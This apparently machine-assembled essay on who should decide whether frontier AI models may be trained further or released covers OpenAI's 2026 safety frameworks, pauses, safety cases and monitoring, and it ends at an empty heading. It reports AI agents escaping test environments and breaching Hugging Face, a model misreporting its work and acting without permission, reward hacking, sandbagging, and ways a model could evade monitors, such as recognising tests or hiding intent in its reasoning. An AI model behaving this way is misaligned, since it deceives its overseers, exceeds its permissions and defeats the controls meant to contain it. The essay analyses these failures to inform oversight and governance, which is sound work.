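# Who should decide whether an AI model is safe to train further or release: company judgement or external safety criteria

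## How AI companies decide what to train and what to release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have until now decided for themselves when to start or continue a larger training run and when to release the result. Many have published a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will put in place if a model acquires them. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed tying these decisions to stated safety criteria, either shared among developers or set and enforced by public bodies. Whether that would improve on company judgement depends a good deal on how the companies decide now.

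### From pretraining to release

Work on a model begins with pretraining, the largest training phase, in which the model learns to predict text and code. The company has to choose the model's size, the data and the amount of computing power before pretraining starts. It cannot test the model yet, so any judgement about the model's safety is a forecast based on earlier models. Once training is under way, engineers can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals and test them before continuing.

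In the next phase, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training system rewards it for success. The company decides which tasks to set, which tools and networks the model can reach, how closely to watch it and when to stop. A model in this phase can already act on computers, so it can do damage long before any customer uses it.

In July 2026, OpenAI found that a model can be dangerous even during testing. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) left its test environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated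 what the model could do.

OpenAI then paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until it had what it called "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that a model behaves as its developers intend, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. It also required a new monitoring system for RL on its more capable models. OpenAI designed the system to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and running it adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they halt the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, after a model in training gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused again and stopped training and evaluating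 its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese news outlet IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Internal deployment is when a company's own staff and systems use a model, often before any public release. At this stage the company mostly decides which permissions to give the model. At OpenAI, an internally deployed model may have access to the wider internet, the staff's messaging system, and the company's code and infrastructure, so a misbehaving model can reach far more than it could in a sealed test environment. Outsiders see little of this stage unless the company chooses to report on it.

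A company usually has several options when deciding whether to release a model. It can give the model to everyone, to a few vetted customers, or to everyone with some abilities blocked, or it can keep the model back. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a limited release in November 2026, when OpenAI gave a model built to find and exploit security flaws to a small group of approved security researchers. OpenAI also kept back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that autumn.

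OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, groups these steps into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, OpenAI does not yet trust the model's alignment, so it relies on isolation and monitoring and trains frontier models without live internet access. In later stages, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. A larger training run begins within the research stage, so a review between stages does not by itself settle whether that run should start.

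### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, describes the decision process in the most detail. It covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it describes how the harm could occur and sets two capability thresholds at which stated safeguards become necessary.

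A model reaches the "High" threshold when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" when it opens a route that did not exist before. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human involvement. For self-improvement, a model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical if it can fully automate AI research.

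Under its framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must protect the model against theft during development. If the model has High cyber capability, OpenAI also needs safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. For all three categories at the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

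Before deployment, OpenAI staff put the model through automated tests, each with a score set in advance that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. They test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best available tools, but still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from across the company. The SAG can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory work or attacks by expert testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes the ways harm could happen, the protection against each, how well the protections work and how much risk remains. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes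 stronger ones.

This design has two gaps that matter for decisions about further training. First, OpenAI sets no risk threshold limiting the probability and severity of harm it will accept. It sets a target for each safeguard's effectiveness but does not quantify "sufficiently minimize", so the panel has to decide what is sufficient. Second, the process applies to models that OpenAI plans to release and to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier, but during development OpenAI picks a checkpoint for review only if its own forecasts suggest that severe harm is possible before release. A training run that is larger than the last one does not by itself trigger a review.

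OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes every final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The Preparedness Framework defines leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the SAG's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the SAG, so the group cannot hold up a decision by delaying. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and on paper only the board can reverse them. Outside experts may test a model or give an opinion, but they have no vote.

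This arrangement was first seriously tested in August 2026, when OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. On 7 August it paused all Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and cited the framework as its reason, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first Critical one the company had given. The threshold therefore led a company in a hurry to stop some work, which some critics of voluntary policies would not have predicted. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra seems to have reached that level before the update, and the company announced its safeguards for the model in blog posts.

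### Other frameworks, and how they came about

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is based on a similar idea. In version 2.2, each Capability Threshold comes with Required Safeguards, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 in February 2026, so METR's comparison describes the policy as it stood at the end of 2025.

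Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need for each. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version of the framework. Its levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, and the risks it tracks include harmful manipulation. By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and left it to its usage policies.

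Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. The policies of Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

These policies are recent. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and a company first tried one that September. OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such policies, and four more joined them later. OpenAI's first version barred the release of any model above "medium" risk (Fortune, 2025). The second version, from April 2025, dropped that level and allows the release of a model rated High if it has sufficient safeguards. In May 2026 the company added a separate document to meet Californian and European law,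 but OpenAI (2026) still described the older framework as the foundation of its approach. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework.

The new version does not appear to have come out by late November 2026. Press accounts differed from the start on how firm the plan was. eWeek wrote of "another version" in preparation, while Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* said only that OpenAI was looking to evolve the text. At the end of September, OpenAI issued guidelines for RL training that included safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to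 make training AI models safer* quoted the company as saying it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it was still rating models as Critical. OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its published rules, so outsiders have to work out from its posts what the company requires.

### The criterion and the person who applies it

Much of the debate about company judgement conflates two questions: whether a decision follows a stated criterion or someone's discretion, and whether people inside or outside the company make it. The answers can combine in four ways, three of which have examples in OpenAI's own conduct or statements. The rarest combination is discretion exercised by outsiders. OpenAI came close to proposing it when it wrote about AI systems that improve their successors with no human taking part. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes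 the company as saying that whether and how to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices".

| | Insiders decide | Outsiders decide |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated criterion** | Real: OpenAI pauses Astra work under its Critical threshold, August 2026 (Business Standard) | Proposed: a regulator allows a training run only if it meets a published standard, much as aviation authorities certify aircraft |
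| **Discretion** | Real: OpenAI holds its largest RL run until it has "more evidence of alignment", with no stated amount (The Tribune) | Proposed: the public decides, through democratic choice, whether fully automated self-improvement goes ahead (Business Today) |

The rows are not fully separate. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so applying the stated criterion still involves discretion. A company can use that discretion cautiously. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the new laws, records that the company has treated models as over a threshold when it merely could not rule that out. But the same wording would allow a less careful management to treat such models as below the threshold.

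Company judgement and external criteria can also overlap, because writing a criterion and applying it are separate tasks. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds. Under Pachocki's proposal of 22 November 2026, no single company would write its own criterion. Developers would instead commit to common limits, based partly on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text), and would not cross them until the ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply. The proposal's central passage, quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026),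 also does not name anyone to rule on whether a developer has reached the milestone.

The arguments on each side are easier to judge if the question of who decides is kept separate from the question of how to measure safety. If the worry is that a chief executive with a product to launch will judge its safety too leniently, a sharper threshold would only partly help, since the same chief executive would be reading the test results. Handing the decision to a regulator doesn't help if the worry is that nobody can yet measure whether a model is safe to train further, because the regulator would have the same inadequate tests.

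## What a criterion for continuing training contains

A criterion for continuing training is a stated condition that a developer must show is met before starting, continuing or expanding a training run. To be usable, it must specify what triggers the check, what evidence the developer must produce, how much evidence is enough, who judges it, and what happens if the evidence falls short. If a criterion omits any of these, that part of the decision is left to the discretion of whoever is in charge at the time.

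OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms during RL is a simple example of all five. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the trigger is an alert that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. The rule covers models that use tools and are at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The evidence is the record of what the model did, including its actions and any available reasoning. That evidence is enough if it establishes that the alert was a false positive. The safety, security and research teams make that judgement, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot reach it in time. The burden of proof is on the case for continuing, because staff must treat an alert they cannot explain as real.

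OpenAI's condition for its largest planned RL run, "more evidence of alignment", was much looser. The company used smaller training runs and evaluations to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked, so the kind of evidence was clear enough. But nobody outside the company could have told from that phrase whether the run would start in a week or a year.

### Why training needs its own check

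METR found that companies' safety policies typically include tests during training as well as before and after deployment. Testing during training is harder, but it protects against a risk that a release check cannot.

eWeek reported that the model that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so a check just before release would have come too late, however good the tests. Yet the framework OpenAI wrote for Californian and European law mainly covers models it has already deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight.

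Training also changes the model while the company is assessing it. Before a release, testers can examine the model that customers will use, but during a run they examine a checkpoint, and the model has usually changed by the time they have results. A good result therefore supports a decision to continue only if the developer also assumes a limit on how much the model can change before the next test. RL makes this assumption harder to rely on because a model can learn to earn its reward in ways nobody intended (reward hacking), so a bad behavior that was absent at one checkpoint may be present at the next.

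Developers can deal with this by building in a margin. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety assessment that allows for a year of improvements in the tools and prompts around a model, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the computing power used in pretraining. Once the developer exceeds this margin, the assessment lapses and the developer has to prepare a new one. The sketch is mainly meant for released models, but a margin would also work for a training run in progress, where it would set how far training could go between checks. A smaller margin would interrupt training more often but shorten the time that developers rely on old results.

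Before a run starts, a company has only plans and forecasts to show. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a company could disclose then: the run's expected dates and computing power, a description of the training data (including how much biological sequence data it contains), the expected capability level, and the plan for monitoring risks during the run. A sensible criterion would allow a run to start on the basis of these disclosures but require test results before it continues much further.

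OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had one threshold for deployment and another for further training, a distinction the blogger thezvi welcomed in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The second version, which OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), keeps this distinction in its High and Critical thresholds.

### Compute, capability and risk as triggers

A developer can base the trigger for a check on the size of the training run, what the model can do, or how much harm it might cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared all three in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

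A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must meet stricter requirements. A big advantage of this measure is that developers know the figure, at least roughly, before the run starts. However, compute is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

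OpenAI's first framework had a trigger of this kind. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company was to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective training compute (compute adjusted for more efficient training methods) doubled. An eightfold increase would have required at least three rounds of tests. The rule is crude, but it doesn't let a company skip the tests just because it expects reassuring results.

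Capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, are closer to the harm itself. They can also change what a company does quite quickly. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it extended its new monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The drawback is that a developer can only measure a capability once the model has it, so it has to forecast or keep testing. (Perplexity, on which Pachocki would partly base the industry's common limits, is a capability measure of a very general kind.)

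A capability threshold also works only for abilities that somebody has defined. In 2025, OpenAI listed "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards as research categories, for which it was still developing tests and had set no High or Critical level. This gap is a problem for a check on training because these abilities would make the check itself unreliable.

A risk threshold limits the risk of harm directly. For example, a company might require that its model not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. In principle this is the best of the three kinds of threshold, because compute and capability matter only insofar as they lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues add that setting the limit in advance makes it harder for a company to wait for its results before deciding what risk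 is acceptable. A risk threshold also leaves the company free to choose whichever safeguards work best.

But nobody can estimate these risks reliably. A company whose risk estimate has to fall below a limit also has a reason to produce a low one. And someone has to decide how much possible harm a model's benefits justify, which isn't a technical question.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first state how much risk it accepts. It would then identify how a model could cause harm, estimate the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit, and work out which safeguards would bring the risk back below it. Reaching that capability level would trigger the safeguards, and the company would rely mainly on this threshold in daily decisions. Risk estimates may also inform decisions directly, but on present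 evidence they should not determine them. American nuclear regulators already use risk thresholds in a similar way, to decide which safety measures are adequate.

This seems a reasonable compromise, but the capability threshold is then only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it. A company that sets capability thresholds without stating a risk threshold, as most had done by 2024, still accepts some level of risk but hasn't said how much.

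### How much is enough, and who should set the limit

Older industries set numerical limits on risk. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

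To illustrate a risk threshold for AI, Buhl and colleagues give an example in which a system's risk is unacceptable if its probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million or more per year. They do not propose this figure as a standard.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to define such limits, but want companies to start experimenting with them now. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a University of Oxford white paper. The experts rated their agreement with up to 98 statements. They generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and authorities can enforce, and worried that companies would underestimate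 risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a limit.

The experts disagreed about what compute thresholds are good for, although they widely accepted that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable. Most thought that a company should disclose publicly when it passes a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Expert opinion therefore offered the least guidance on the fifth element, what follows from failure.

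The survey is decent evidence that sole control by companies was unpopular among specialists, and weaker evidence for anything more specific. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a suitable tool, and they concede that their questions may have implied that thresholds were suitable. Schuett had also co-written the 2024 paper on risk thresholds, so the two works are not independent.

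### How a safety case works

To show that it has met a safety threshold, a developer needs an argument. Engineers in other dangerous industries write such arguments down as safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case in terms of whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy, and most of the thinking about AI safety cases began with deployment. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer could also write one to decide whether to begin a training run.

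Safety cases spread in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown that their designs followed fixed rules. Critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through whether its own system was safe. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue that it is safe.

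The developer first states a claim and the conditions under which it is meant to hold. It breaks the claim into sub-claims that would together make it true, and gives evidence for each one, such as test results or an inspection. It then looks for defeaters, which are facts that would undermine the argument even if all the evidence were accurate. An internal or external reviewer examines the finished argument before it goes to the people who make the decision.

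To satisfy this standard, a company has to both show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. As part of that explanation, it has to defend where it set the thresholds.

Buhl and colleagues describe several ways to argue that a model is safe enough. The easiest is to argue that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Otherwise the developer has to argue that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause it. Once OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, it could no longer rely on the easiest argument for that risk.

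Critics say that safety cases create false confidence because a good one is very hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

### A worked example

Suppose a company saves a checkpoint every week during a large RL run. The claim is that the run can continue for another week, in its current isolated cluster and under its current monitoring, without unacceptable risk of severe harm. The claim would no longer hold if staff began using the model for ordinary work or someone connected the cluster to the internet. The company might divide the claim as follows.

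| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment:** training has not taught the model to work against its developers | Behaviour tests on the latest checkpoint; a search of the training tasks for rewards that a model could earn by cheating; a review of last week's actions | The model recognised the tests and behaved better in them than it does elsewhere |
| **Containment:** the model could not reach outside systems if it tried | Other strong models and human experts attack the isolated environment and fail to get out | Next week's model is more skilled than the attackers were, or someone has changed a setting since the attack |
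| **Monitoring:** staff would notice an attempt and stop it in time | The monitor catches examples of misbehaviour that staff have planted; timed drills of the shutdown procedure | The model misbehaves in a way that nobody thought to plant, or without revealing its intention in its reasoning |

These defeaters are not far-fetched: OpenAI's own network isolation failed during the September incident that IT之家 reported.

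Evaluators are also testing sub-claims of this kind. Apollo Research is one of four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. It is examining whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether tough tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The blogger thezvi quotes this list in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first three questions concern alignment, the last concerns monitoring, and none concerns containment.

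Some invented numbers show how the sub-claims combine. Say that in any week there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model tries to get out, a 1 in 100 chance that containment fails if it does, and a 1 in 100 chance that the monitors then miss it. If the failures are independent, the company can multiply these:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one unnoticed escape in a million weeks, or roughly a 1 in 19,000 chance over a year of training. The risk stays below the illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million a year only if no more than about 1 in 500 such escapes end in an event that kills 1,000 people.

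But the failures probably aren't independent. A model clever enough to escape its isolated environment is likely to be good at avoiding the monitors too. If the monitors miss half of such a model's escapes, the yearly chance of an unnoticed escape rises fiftyfold, to about 1 in 385. To stay within the risk limit, no more than about 1 in 26,000 of these escapes could end in disaster. The answer depends almost entirely on how often an escape would lead to mass deaths and how closely the failures are linked, and nobody knows either. This is a good reason to follow Koessler and colleagues and not base the decision on a risk estimate alone.

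A reviewer can still use the argument without trusting the arithmetic. If the reviewer finds a defeater that the company cannot answer, the claim fails and the run stops. The company can then gather more evidence, strengthen a safeguard, or make a weaker claim, such as that the run may continue for one day with extra staff watching. Even if the claim succeeds, it expires at the next checkpoint, and the company has to make it again about the changed model.

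### OpenAI's September guidelines

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI publicly adopted much of this approach. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings its own complications. The Indian Express noted that the guidelines apply only to RL, not to internal or external deployment. They also do not cover pretraining.

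The technical part has the same three headings as the worked example. To support alignment, OpenAI wants people and AI agents to search the training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit, and automated graders to penalise cheating. The graders should not see the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks could learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a blocking threshold for that rate.

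For containment, OpenAI recommends repeatedly using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own isolated environments. It also wants to keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. For monitoring, it wants a system that catches nearly all the misbehaviour it is designed to detect. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically.

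The guidelines on who decides are more unusual. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a process in which the training team writes a safety argument and a person from another team then writes a dissent report, which is in effect an organised search for reasons the argument might fail. The training team has to respond to the report. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies on the argument.

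Senior leaders responsible for a run should also answer for its safety in their performance reviews, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The company should be able to trace where it has used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate data or grade another model, so that it can undo the effects. After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to find the cause by experiment and publish what they learned.

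The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought that the full list would put OpenAI far ahead of existing practice but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Two of the post's complaints are worth taking seriously: the board and ordinary technical staff should also have vetoes, so that the decision is not left to a single layer of management, and an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. The second matters because the calculation in the worked example starts with the chance that a model tries to escape, which a company cannot estimate well if it records only successful escapes.

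### The November reviews

On 18 November, OpenAI described the safety reviews it conducts as a model moves from research to internal deployment and then to external deployment. In each review, the company asks whether its protections, taken together, are sufficient for the model's capabilities and for what the model can access. A change of setting triggers the review, so even an unchanged model needs a new one when employees start using it for practical work.

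The two documents mostly complement each other. The September guidelines cover a run that continues inside the research stage, and the November reviews cover a model that leaves that stage. Neither covers the start of a new pretraining run. OpenAI also wrote in November that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that this review is not always compulsory.

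By then, OpenAI also had a system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the system requires every research job in which a model works as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. Each time the job needs output from a model, Control Room checks whether the job still has permission to run. When someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, all requests fail. This is much firmer than a policy that relies on a research team to stop its own work.

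Safety cases were an aspiration in September and a condition for running a job six weeks later, which is a little odd. OpenAI probably now uses the term for documents that fall short of what an aviation engineer would call a safety case, although it may have made very fast progress.

### What OpenAI leaves open

Of the five elements, OpenAI has worked out the evidence and the consequences of failure in most detail. The trigger is broadly clear because the guidelines apply to every frontier RL run, but OpenAI does not appear to have set how often a long run needs renewed approval. It is also clear who the judges are, and all of them work for OpenAI. Outside assessors complement the company's safety cases but do not vote on them.

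The largest gap is the lack of a standard for how much evidence is enough. OpenAI recommends a blocking threshold for models that recognise tests, but it does not appear to have published the level. It asks for high recall without giving a percentage, and for sufficient protection without saying how much risk is acceptable. The senior leaders who review a run therefore know what they have to read, but no stated result requires them to refuse approval. Any one of them can veto a run, which partly makes up for this, but this safeguard depends on OpenAI appointing someone cautious enough to use it.

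## The case for leaving the decision with the company

Few people make the whole case for company judgement in one place. Parts of it appear in OpenAI's policies and in remarks by Mark Zuckerberg and President Trump, and some of the best evidence for it comes from executives who now want outside limits. The argument is that a model's developers know it best, can stop it within hours and can change their methods as they learn. They also bear the consequences of their mistakes. An outside body would be slower and might enforce a rule that measures the wrong thing.

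### Why insiders might judge better

Developers can watch a model at work long before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Outside examiners who had only the old tests would presumably have passed the model.

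Developers can also inspect a model's internal activity. The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August starts with detectors that do this at every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which review the model's actions and reasoning. An outsider would need close to an employee's access to run a check like this.

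The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best example in favour of company discretion. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more often dishonest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Neither fault is among the three capabilities for which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds, so a regulator enforcing those thresholds as written would have had no grounds to block the release for either.

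Companies can also act quickly. On 20 July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. During its September pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, fixed the flaws they found and restarted training on 1 October. The restart came 11 days after the pause began, according to OpenAI's statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It's hard to imagine a public agency completing an inspection and relicensing in that time.

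Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar point about governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei still wants legislation, so he agrees that governments move slowly but not that companies should be left alone.

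Rules also go out of date. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, when the risks it covers were still theoretical. If a legislature had copied the 2023 text into law, developers might still be following it. OpenAI says it keeps the framework separate from the document it wrote to comply with European and Californian law so that the framework can reflect its evolving practices without depending on compute thresholds fixed in law.

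OpenAI used this freedom after July. It had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier RL runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not covered every other use of models with tools. By 18 August it had extended the monitoring to all RL training and evaluations with tools on its more capable models.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, favours regulation, but her account of the field gives another reason for caution about fixed rules. In an interview published as WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, she said that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely and that companies are improvising. If she is right, a legislature that set a detailed standard today would also be guessing.

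### What a company has to lose

A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers and investors, and a court may make it pay damages. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so a serious accident would have been especially damaging to either.

Companies sometimes have commercial as well as safety reasons to withhold a model. An agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, for example, is a bad product. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

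The courts are a less predictable threat. In late September, Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. thezvi was unsure whether the lawsuit had merit, but thought it could encourage more caution by making companies answer for the harm they do. thezvi added that some damage during training might be acceptable if it stayed well within what OpenAI could pay and OpenAI did pay, but that the threat of a lawsuit is much less effective when the damage has no such limit.

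This is a serious weakness, because these decisions concern harms as large as thousands of deaths. A company that caused harm on that scale would probably go bankrupt before it had compensated everyone, so its expected loss is smaller than society's. A share sale also gives the company a reason to hurry. Customers can punish only the faults they notice, and they don't see most of what a model does during training.

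### Opposition to outside limits as such

Some people oppose outside limits regardless of how well companies judge safety. By mid-September 2026, President Trump had rejected AI guardrails, saying that the only one needed was a "strong and smart" president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). On 29 September, he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and he vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Taken literally, his first remark would leave the decision to the president, but in practice the companies decide if there are no binding rules.

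Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If each company delays a model when it has a problem, there is no need to hold back a competitor whose model does not. But everyone else has to trust each company to find the problem.

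The host of Toner's interview described small AI firms that regard the big companies' calls for regulation as "kind of a scam", meant to keep the current leaders ahead. Their worry is reasonable, because safety documentation, outside audits and constant monitoring cost money, and a company with billions in revenue can absorb those costs more easily than a start-up. The leaders would also have the most influence over the details of the rules.

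Toner thinks a well-designed law would avoid this by placing the heaviest duties on frontier companies, which would give others room to catch up. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site. That answers much of the objection, though a start-up that did catch up would face the full cost just as it began to compete. The objection is about how to write the rules, and is no reason to think that the incumbents judge their own models well.

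### What the companies did in 2026

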